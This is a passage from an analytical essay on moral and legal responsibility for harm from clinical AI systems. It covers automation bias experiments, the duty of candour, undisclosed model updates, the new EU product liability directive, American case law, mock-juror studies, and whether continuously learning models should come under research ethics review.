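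One response is that whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the result. Lang and colleagues think this holds when someone uses software to carry out a decision already made, such as running a lottery for scarce beds. The radiologist, however, was still deciding what to do and used the system's output as evidence.

They therefore accept that a responsibility gap exists, and propose that the parties fill it by voluntarily taking responsibility for harm that was not their fault. Clinicians and hospitals would explain the system's role to patients and answer for past harm, while developers would try to anticipate errors and stop them recurring. All of these parties chose to make or use a system they knew was opaque, so it is wrong for them to refuse to deal with the consequences.

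The division of labour is sensible, but Lang and colleagues treat too much of it as voluntary. Testing a new version and correcting known faults are already part of a developer's job. A developer who neglects them has failed in an ordinary duty, so there is no responsibility gap for anyone to fill voluntarily.

### The rule that the clinician remains responsible

Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds that they remain responsible for decisions they make with the help of digital systems. The rule is clear and gives the patient at least one person to ask. It correctly gives doctors the role of answering for the treatment, because they chose it and can say why. But a doctor who must answer for a decision is not necessarily to blame for the system's mistakes.

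Habli and colleagues use the AI Clinician to show how little control a doctor may have. This research system recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Doctors cannot change how it weighs the data, and its designers could not build in everything a doctor cares about. For example, it might recommend more fluid for a patient who is visibly waterlogged, because hospital records do not capture the water that patients lose through skin and breath.

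Leaving the final decision to the doctor does not fully settle who is responsible. The system adds little if doctors work out every treatment themselves, but doctors who accept its advice blindly have even less control and understanding. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody involved fully meets the traditional conditions for blame, and that assessments of responsibility should include developers and safety engineers.

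The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because doctors can check the AI Clinician's advice against what they see at the bedside without repeating the whole calculation. We already expect them to question an implausible result from a laboratory analyser, although they do not control how it works either. But this defence of the rule assumes that doctors notice when the advice is wrong.

### How often clinicians catch a wrong output

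Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

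| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Training in AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group's first-choice diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 points lower.

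The size of the effect varies widely. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray reading, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* (2026), a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, found that they accepted half of the incorrect recommendations although they trusted them less. It contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on any AI advice.

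Doctors did much better in the most realistic of these experiments. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a nurse. The physicians said they would stop 83% of unsafe dose recommendations, or 92% counting cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. However, these recommendations were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively.

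The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, which would be intolerable in a real product. If only 10 in every 1,000 were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 unsafe recommendations and 287 safe ones. They would probably be less suspicious of such a system, but then they would catch fewer of its errors. Stopping a safe recommendation does not necessarily harm the patient, because the physician may choose another reasonable dose. But a hospital cannot expect physicians to catch nearly every rare error and seldom reject good advice.

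It is fair to expect a doctor to override a system when the doctor has relevant information that it lacks and enough time to act on it, as with the waterlogged patient. This expectation is much less fair when the system detects patterns that no doctor can see, which may be the reason the hospital bought it. Doctors can also learn where a system tends to fail, but they depend on the developer and the hospital to tell them.

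Hospitals also have to let clinicians override the system without punishment. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes clinicians who are held responsible both for harm caused by following AI and for departing from standard protocols. They may then follow the system only when it agrees with them, which makes it nearly useless. Hospitals often leave the division of duties vague too. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) mentions a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

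### What a doctor can tell a harmed patient

Healthcare providers in England have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient truthfully what is known about it and apologise. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) argues that opaque systems can prevent doctors from meeting the ethical side of this duty, which includes explaining how they reached a decision.

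In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department tired, unwell and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. Investigators find that she takes beta-blockers, which had slowed her heart, and that the model relies heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of risk. They cannot find out why the model gave her confusion so little weight, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

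Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish ordinary uncertainty, where doctors do not yet know why something happened but can investigate, from opacity that someone designed into the system. They accept that doctors need not explain the mathematics, but say a meaningful explanation would give the main clinical features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and how reliable the system is for patients like the one being treated. They want hospitals to require such explanations from high-risk systems, and think it presumptively wrong to use a system that foreseeably stops doctors from justifying their decisions to patients.

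The case does not quite support such a strong conclusion. Much of the obstacle is the vendor's secrecy, which a contract could remove. If the hospital has kept that version of the model, it can rerun the record with a faster heart rate, or with no mention of confusion, and see whether the rating changes. Testing can measure error rates for patients on beta-blockers even if no one can interpret the model. Only the reasoning in medical terms may be unobtainable, because a large network may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

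The doctor could then truthfully tell the woman that the system rated her as low risk, that staff saw her later because they relied on this rating, and that her medication probably hid a warning sign. The doctor should add that nobody knows why her confusion counted for so little. This answer is disappointing, but it is more honest than presenting a chart of Shapley values as the system's reasons, since Ibrahim and Hudson themselves warn that such methods can misrepresent the model.

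Lang and colleagues offer a sample apology in which the radiologist tells the patient that they relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, did not recommend a biopsy, and are sorry to have failed in their duty. The apology is humane, but it doesn't mention that the radiologist had suspected cancer and changed their mind because of the system, which is what the patient would most want to know. A doctor who takes the blame too readily can also hide the part the developer and the hospital played.

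### A wrong output after an undisclosed update

Suppose a doctor has used a sepsis alert for a year and has learned that it seldom misses sepsis in patients with kidney disease. The developer retrains the model, which now misses sepsis more often in these patients, and nobody tells the ward staff. A patient with kidney disease and borderline symptoms gets a low score. The doctor decides to wait, and the patient dies.

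The doctor helped cause the death and has to answer for the decision to wait, but is not to blame unless the patient was so obviously ill that any competent doctor would have acted. Expecting the doctor to notice the change unaided would be unreasonable, since people in the puzzle experiment Buijsman describes did not adjust when their chatbot got worse.

Who else is to blame depends on what happened before the release.

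| What happened | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The developer's tests showed more missed cases, and it told nobody | The developer |
| The developer told the hospital, which did not tell the ward | The hospital |
| The developer did not check patients with kidney disease, though it knew hospitals used the alert for them | The developer, because its ignorance was negligent |
| The developer tested carefully, but had too few such patients to detect the change | Nobody for the error, though the developer may be at fault for not announcing the update |

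Matthias's account of the manual supports the same conclusion. If a manual gives users control by telling them what a machine will do, an undisclosed update removes that control, and much of the responsibility should return to the manufacturer. Only the last row describes a real responsibility gap, and that gap is narrow.

As in the stroke-triage example, a notice might not have changed what the doctor did. The developer is to blame for not giving one either way, but it is to blame for the death only if a notice would probably have prevented it.

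### A right output that the doctor overrides

In the reverse case, the system rates a tumour as malignant, the radiologist thinks it is benign and does not recommend a biopsy, and the system turns out to be right.

There is no responsibility gap here, because the radiologist made the decision, knew the system's record and could have ordered the biopsy. But a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. As the earlier worked example showed, a system that is more accurate than a doctor can still be wrong in many of the cases where they disagree, so a doctor who sometimes overrides it will often be right.

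Whether a radiologist is to blame for overriding a system that correctly flagged a cancer depends on the reason for overriding it. If the radiologist knew that earlier surgery had left a scar in that spot, and that the system had no record of the operation, the decision may have been reasonable even though it was wrong. General distrust of computers would not be a good enough reason. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so even a moderate chance that the system is right calls for a biopsy or at least a second opinion. Opacity reduces the blame somewhat, because a radiologist who could see what the system had found might have looked again.

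After such a death, the record shows that the system's output was "malignant" and the doctor disagreed, which makes the doctor look at fault. A doctor who follows a wrong output has a better excuse on record. Doctors who think about this will defer to the system even when they have good reasons not to. A hospital can counteract this tendency by having doctors note their reasons at the time and by reviewing a sample of all disagreements, including those in which the doctor turned out to be right.

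## Legal liability and the right to an explanation

If the sepsis patient's family sues, the court will decide only whether the family has proved a legal claim. The family can lose even if somebody was at fault, because the hospital and the developer hold most of the evidence.

### What an injured patient has to prove

The family can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, the developer under product liability law, or both.

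| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient must prove | The defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the harm | The product was defective and the defect caused the harm |
| How opacity gets in the way | It is hard to say whether a competent doctor would have doubted the output | It is hard to tell a defect from the occasional error of a reasonably safe product |
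| How updating gets in the way | The doctor may have relied on the record of an earlier version | The version that failed may differ from the one anybody tested |

In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, a rule that dates from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors may have no settled practice on when to override a new AI system. American malpractice law varies by state, but it also relies on expert witnesses to say what a competent doctor would have done.

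One missed case does not prove a defect, since even an alert that works as described misses some cases. In design-defect claims, many American states also require the patient to identify a safer design the maker could have used, which is difficult when the patient's expert cannot work out what the model learned.

Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose an update raises the number of cases the alert misses from 20 to 30 in every 100. If the new version misses everyone the old one missed, the update caused only 10 of the 30 misses. A family with only these averages can show just a one-in-three chance that the old version would have sent an alert, and English courts require more than 50%. An expert can find out whether it would have done so by rerunning the patient's record on the old version.

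The family would then have to show that an alert would have saved the patient. If doctors respond in time to 70% of such alerts, and early treatment saves 60% of the patients who would otherwise die, an alert would have had a 42% chance of saving the patient. The claim would fail in England, where the House of Lords refused in *Gregg v Scott* (2005) to compensate a patient for losing a less-than-even chance of recovery. Many American states allow partial compensation for a lost chance.

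### What the hospital needs to record

The hospital can rerun the record only if it has kept the model version, the threshold, the inputs as the model received them, the output, the time, and whether the output appeared on anyone's screen. The patient's chart is a poor substitute for the saved inputs, because it may include laboratory results that staff entered or corrected after the model ran. Somebody also has to keep a working copy of each old version of the model.

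A rerun may be impossible for a tool that runs on a hosted language model, so the hospital should save the original text.

These records also protect careful defendants. A doctor can use them to show that the screen displayed a low score, and a developer to show that the hospital had raised the threshold.

### The new European product liability law

The European Union has removed some of these obstacles by revising its product liability rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. Software now counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or on a supplier's servers, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

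The directive does not treat information, such as the content of an e-book, as a product. The maker of a tool that writes consultation summaries might argue that a false diagnosis in a summary is only information. This argument looks weak, because the patient's complaint would be about the software that produced the diagnosis.

Several organisations may be liable for the same harm, and the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. If a foundation model makes a device defective, the model's supplier may be liable alongside the device maker. If volunteers developed the model as free software outside any commercial activity, only the device maker is liable. A hospital that builds a system for its own use can also be liable as a manufacturer, probably even in a publicly funded health service, since the directive covers products made to provide such services. The same applies to a hospital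 that substantially modifies a system it bought, outside the maker's control, unless it proves that the harm came from a part it did not change.

The European Parliament and Council's directive defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. The legislators had smoke alarms in mind, but a sepsis alert is very similar. The directive doesn't specify how many missed cases are too many, so courts must decide.

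A warning cannot make an unsafe product safe, so a maker could not escape liability merely by telling clinicians to check every output. Foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and after so many experiments on automation bias, a maker would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen that doctors would follow wrong advice.

#### Updates and missing updates

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software or an update within its control, and being able to supply updates is enough for control. In the earlier example of an undisclosed update that missed more sepsis in patients with kidney disease, the developer could not defend itself by showing that the original version was safe. A company that designs a product to develop unexpected behaviour also remains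 liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This answers Matthias's worry about learning machines as it applies to compensation, whether or not anyone deserves moral blame.

The defence also fails if the product became defective because it lacked an update "necessary to maintain safety". The directive's introductory text mainly discusses security flaws, but the quoted phrase could also cover a model that has become dangerous through drift, which a court would have to decide. The directive creates no separate duty to issue updates, and releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. The second rule is sensible because makers would otherwise have a legal reason to delay improvements.

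Manufacturers still have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was in their control. Opacity alone should not excuse them, because testing can reveal that a model misses patients with kidney disease even if nobody can say why.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient whose claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean producing new documents. A patient's family could reasonably ask for a comparison of how the system's last two versions performed on similar patients.

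In some circumstances the court must presume part of the patient's case, although the manufacturer can present evidence to the contrary.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | A defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
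| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causation is likely | The defect, causation or both |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. The European Parliament and Council mention that proof can be difficult when a case involves machine learning or an innovative medical device, or when a patient would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The patient has to argue that proof is excessively difficult but does not have to prove that difficulty.

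How much this helps depends on the country. Where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, having to show only that something is likely makes a claim meaningfully easier to prove. In Ireland, where the ordinary civil standard is already more likely than not, it may change little. In the example with the 42% chance of survival, a court might presume causation because death from untreated sepsis is a typical result of a missed alert, but the manufacturer could use the 42% figure to argue that the patient would probably have died anyway.

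The court also presumes a defect if EU or national law requires a product to be able to record its own operation and it cannot. The AI Act contains such a requirement for high-risk systems, but the requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Under the Act, providers and hospitals need only keep the logs for six months unless other law provides otherwise, while the patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. A hospital could therefore comply with the Act and still delete the best evidence about a death after six months.

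### Which patients the new rules will help

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. The law firm Reed Smith's survey of the member states, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), notes that the original text gave the date as December 9 and that the EU has since corrected it.

The 1985 rules still apply to older products. A substantial modification, including one made through an update or continuous learning, makes a product new for this purpose, but a minor update does not. The directive takes its definition of "substantial" mainly from product safety law. Planned changes do not count as substantial under the AI Act, so an alert first sold in 2025 might stay under the old rules through years of retraining. Two patients harmed on the same day by similar software could then have very different chances of proving a claim.

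Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will probably be late. Around August 2026, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software developer's blog (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany has since passed its law and published it on October 27. In Austria, the justice ministry's consultation on a draft ended on November 12, but the government had not sent parliament a bill by December 4.

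Until a state puts the directive into national law, a patient there generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient may have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws may also differ, although the directive is meant to make them uniform. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the rule on excessive difficulty, and that Finland will not let manufacturers use the limits of scientific knowledge as a defence. The directive allows countries to exclude that defence, but the less demanding wording may end up in court.

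In the United Kingdom, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the directive, according to *Transposition Time* by the law firm CMS. The rest of the country keeps the Consumer Protection Act 1987, under which it is still unclear whether software supplied on its own is a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025.

#### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

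The product liability rules do not make it easier to prove that a doctor or hospital was negligent. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive that would have helped with fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume causation.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal. The AI Act is not enough in clinical care, because it regulates how organisations make and use systems but gives injured patients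 no compensation. If a hospital sets a reckless threshold on a sound product, the patient has to rely on national negligence law.

### American law and the few cases so far

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over the design or warnings of a device that passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device cleared by the 510(k) route. Most AI devices are cleared by that route, so their makers lack this protection.

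American patients face a different obstacle, because courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha (2024) searched court decisions and found 51 cases in which software had allegedly contributed to a physical injury. Most involved conventional software, so the cases are only a rough guide to how courts will treat models that learn from data.

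Two lawsuits in Texas, described by Reuters in February 2026 in *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, bear more directly on updates. They concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its maker added AI in 2021, about three years after the device went on sale. Two patients who had strokes after surgery allege that the system misled their surgeons, and one of them also claims that the product was safer before the change. The company that now owns TruDi denies that the AI caused any injury.

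Reuters found that reports to the FDA of problems with TruDi rose sharply after the change, but such reports are unconfirmed and do not establish the cause. They may also have risen because more surgeons were using the device. The parties could test the claim that the earlier version was safer if they still have both versions and recordings of what the system displayed.

Other American litigation is less relevant to clinical care. In a class action against UnitedHealth, patients allege that the insurer used a flawed algorithm to cut off payment for nursing care. A federal judge allowed contract claims to go ahead in February 2025, but the case concerns insurance cover, not a doctor's treatment.

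### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because courts have decided so few cases, researchers have asked members of the public how they would judge a doctor. Before that, in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen had predicted that doctors would be safest from liability when they followed standard care, even if an AI system correctly recommended something else. This would encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

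Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested how accepting or rejecting AI advice affects judgments of doctors in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They gave 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. The stories varied in whether the AI recommended the standard dose or an unusual one, and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not similarly improve their judgments. Participants seemed to give weight to the AI advice as well as to standard care, which suggests that doctors who follow unusual advice face less risk than scholars had feared.

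In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The share who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had found.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
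| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who disagreed with a correct AI fared clearly worse. Those who made the same mistake as the AI did not fare significantly better than those who had no AI, so agreeing with the AI gave them little protection from liability.

Some participants also learned the AI's error rate. In the brain-bleed case, support for the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they heard how often the AI's positive findings were false alarms, and from 50.0% to 34.0% when they heard how rarely the AI missed a bleed. The effects were smaller in the cancer case. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want error rates for the version in use at the time, but after an update these may not have been measured.

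In both studies, people read a short account and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear competing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. The percentages therefore predict verdicts poorly, but the comparison between groups gives doctors some reason to fear a record showing that they overrode a correct output.

### Clinicians as liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) compares the doctor to a heat sink, the metal part that draws heat away from a computer chip. The doctor formally makes the final decision, and so absorbs the legal liability when a system's recommendation is wrong, however little control they had over it. Lawton and colleagues would prefer systems that give doctor and patient information, such as the likely results of each treatment, and leave the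 recommendation to them.

The argument is right that a claim is likely to start with the doctor, because a patient knows the doctor's name and may never have heard of the developer, but it is less accurate about who pays. In England, an NHS hospital normally pays for the negligence of the doctors it employs, through a state-backed scheme. The doctor may still face an investigation and lasting distress, but seldom pays compensation personally. American doctors are more exposed, since many carry their own malpractice insurance.

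The new European rules will probably shift some claims towards manufacturers. If a defective alert and a careless doctor both contribute to a death, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the family. National law may still let the manufacturer recover part of that compensation from the hospital.

#### Ways to share the cost

A developer can agree to indemnify a hospital, which means paying its losses if the product causes harm. Digital Diagnostics, the American maker of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images, says it accepts liability for the system's performance. That is reasonable for a product that makes the diagnosis itself. Sellers of advisory tools have less reason to offer the same terms, and Mello and Guha found that developers often use contracts to shift liability to hospitals. Under European law, a contract cannot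 reduce what the injured patient can claim, but companies and hospitals can still agree on how to divide the cost.

Under enterprise liability, the hospital would be liable for all harm caused by negligence in its care, so patients would not have to work out which employee was at fault. Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed this for American hospitals in 1994. It suits clinical AI fairly well, because the hospital chooses the product, sets the threshold and trains the staff. But it would be unfair for the hospital to bear the cost of harm caused by a supplier's unannounced change to a model, so the hospital would need a right to recover that money from the supplier.

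A compensation fund would pay patients without a finding of fault. New Zealand already does this for injuries caused by treatment. The directive lets member states use such funds, preferably without public money, when nobody is liable for a defective product or the liable company is insolvent. A fund would help the family in the case identified earlier as the one real responsibility gap, where a developer tested carefully but could not have detected the error. But if every company paid the same contribution, careless ones would have no financial reason to improve. Contributions based on each product's record would be better, though new versions have hardly any record.

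### What explanation patients can demand

A patient may want an explanation without wanting to sue anyone. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to their personal data. In *FT v DW* (2023), the Court of Justice held that patients can have a free first copy of their medical records, even if they want it for a legal claim. This right should cover a risk score in the record, but a list of scores would not give the patient an explanation.

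The GDPR goes further for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome.

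That is a counterfactual explanation, and a company can produce one for a model nobody can interpret, as long as it still has the version that made the decision. The Court also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret, as an AI vendor might, must submit the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests case by case.

Patients may find it hard to rely on the rule because a doctor usually makes the final decision. But in an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a triage score that staff almost always follow might qualify, while a sepsis alert that prompts a doctor to examine the patient probably would not. The Court has not decided a clinical case of this kind. British law similarly reserves its main safeguards for significant decisions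 made without meaningful human involvement.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that humans make on the basis of a high-risk system's output, but it does not cover an ordinary sepsis alert or mammography system. A person who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems listed in Annex III, whereas medical devices are usually classed as high-risk under the product safety laws in Annex I.

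Annex III lists emergency patient triage and some systems that decide who is eligible for public health care. A triage device can fall under both annexes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) addresses such overlaps and requires the provider to follow the device-law procedure for assessing conformity. This requirement concerns approval and does not appear to remove the device from Annex III, so patients should keep the right to an explanation. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules for Annex III systems start on December 2, 2027, and the right may have little practical effect before then.

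The woman whom a triage system wrongly rated as low risk could then ask the hospital what part the rating played in her wait. The hospital would have to tell her that staff relied on the rating. It is less clear whether the hospital would also have to find out why the model gave her confusion so little weight, since Article 86 refers to the system's role in the decision and not to its inner workings. A patient whose sepsis alert failed in the same hospital would have no right under Article 86 to either explanation.

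## Keeping ethical review, consent and technology assessment current

Ethics committees, health technology agencies and hospitals have to judge a system before it affects patients, whereas a court examines the version that has already harmed someone. Hospitals may keep relying on those early assessments long after the developer has updated the system. The sepsis alert in the first section had been studied with ethics approval, but the developer had released two newer versions by the night the patient died.

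### Three assessments and what makes them out of date

In research ethics review, a committee decides whether a study involving patients may go ahead. In health technology assessment (HTA), assessors judge whether a treatment or device does enough good for a health service to pay for it, and they often consider legal and ethical questions too. A hospital may do its own review before it starts using a system.

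| | What it examines | When | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics review | The risks to participants, how researchers select them and what they tell them | Before the study starts | A change that the study's protocol does not cover, or a newly discovered risk |
| HTA | Benefits, harms and costs compared with current care | Usually after a regulator authorises the product and before a health service pays for it | A version with different accuracy or a different price, or better care without it |
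| Hospital review | How the system performs on local patients, and whether staff can respond to its outputs | Before the system goes into use | An update, a new threshold, new equipment or a different mix of patients |

An ethics committee may rightly approve a trial of an alert that turns out to be useless, because the trial is meant to test whether the alert is useful. An alert may also be good value for a country but not for a hospital with too few night staff to respond to it.

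All three kinds of reviewer have to estimate risk and bias in advance, and opacity makes this harder. They can check a readable model for terms that make no clinical sense, like the one for asthma, but they can test an opaque model only on the groups of patients they think of. In the earlier triage example, a reviewer would have had to think of testing patients who take beta-blockers to find the error those drugs caused.

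Testing every possible patient group is unrealistic. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with sepsis and divides them by sex, four age bands, five ethnic groups, kidney disease and use of beta-blockers. That makes 160 groups with an average of about six patients each, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Reviewers often have even less evidence. The review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* cites an investigation of FDA-cleared devices in which fewer than one in five had been evaluated prospectively or at several sites.

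An update makes the estimates out of date even if the AUROC stays the same, as it did when the AEGIS model was retrained. If each alert takes £50 of staff time, the first version costs £6,600 per 1,000 admissions, or about £92 for each patient with sepsis it flags. The retrained version costs £2,800 more and flags nine more patients with sepsis, or about £311 for each additional patient. The extra cost may still be worth paying, but an agency that had assessed only the first version would not have considered it.

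### The argument that continuous learning is research

In 2024 Robert Sparrow, Joshua Hatherley, Justin Oakley and Chris Bain argued that when a system keeps learning from patients during their care, this is medical research and ethics committees should oversee it. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Clinical practice aims only to benefit the individual patient, whereas research aims at knowledge that applies to other people. (The distinction comes from the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s.)
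2. Training a clinical model on patients' data is research.
3. Continuous learning is the same process carried on after the system enters use. A patient would usually get the same benefit from a version that did not learn from their data, so the learning is for the sake of later patients.
4. Therefore continuous learning is, on the face of it, research, and the patients whose care involves it are research subjects.

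They make an exception for a device that learns from one patient for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its owner's seizures. The exception no longer applies if the maker also uses what the implant has learned to improve other people's devices.

The four authors also worry about incentives. A maker whose product improves with use has a reason to encourage doctors to use it when the patient doesn't need it, especially if the patient has a rare condition that would provide valuable data. Patients might have to go to extra tests or appointments to provide training labels. The authors admit that this last concern is somewhat speculative.

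They argue that such protection is needed even if the regulator allows only safe changes, because a plan for managing risks exists only where there are risks, and because clinicians' understanding of a system can fall behind even when every change is an improvement. They also think the relationship matters apart from the risk, since a researcher mainly aims to learn something, while a doctor mainly aims to help the patient.

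If they are right, an ethics committee would have to review each such system, and patients would normally have to give written consent. The authors say a committee might waive consent or allow oral consent, depending on the risk.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which supports the conclusion less directly than it seems to. Under US federal rules, a study that uses only non-identifiable patient records generally does not count as human subjects research. Training a model can therefore be research that has no human subjects under those rules.

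The people at risk are also often different from the people who supply the data. Suppose a sepsis model learns from one patient's record in March and, as a result, gives another patient too low a score in May. A consent form signed in March would have told the first patient about the use of their data, but it would not have protected the second, who needed somebody to test the new version. The argument is strongest as a case for testing new versions.

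The argument also applies to systems that don't learn continuously. If training is research, a hospital that retrains its locked sepsis model every January is doing research each time. Hardly any continuously learning systems are in clinical use, so if committees accepted the argument, it would have the most effect on locked models that are retrained periodically.

### Trainees, learning health systems and quality improvement

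The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the argument with a set of commentaries, including one by Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston hospital. According to *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024), Weiss would treat an adaptive system as a learning health worker and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees. Trainees learn from every patient they see, and this is not considered research.

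Comparing an updated model to a trainee doctor is useful because trainees earn independence in stages. A hospital could likewise let a new version work unsupervised only after staff had checked its outputs for a while. But a senior doctor can ask a trainee to explain a decision, and a trainee doesn't lose skills overnight, as a model can after a bad update. A trainee's mistakes also affect only that trainee's patients, while a model's errors can affect patients everywhere it is used.

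Another commentary, listed by ELSIhub, argues in its title that adaptive models "should not be classified as perpetual research" but do need new regulatory solutions. A system that never stops learning does pose a difficulty, because there is no natural point at which anyone has to analyse the results and decide whether it worked, as researchers do when an ordinary study ends.

A broader objection is that health care is supposed to learn as it goes. Foy, Carder and colleagues (2025), in *What should a learning health system look like?*, quote a definition of a learning health system as one or more providers that can learn from their own routine care and improve as a result. They want research and quality improvement to work more closely together. *Guiding principles for the responsible development of artificial intelligence tools for healthcare* treats regular evaluation and improvement of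 AI tools as necessary. On this view, it would be wrong for a hospital to refuse to learn from its sepsis alerts.

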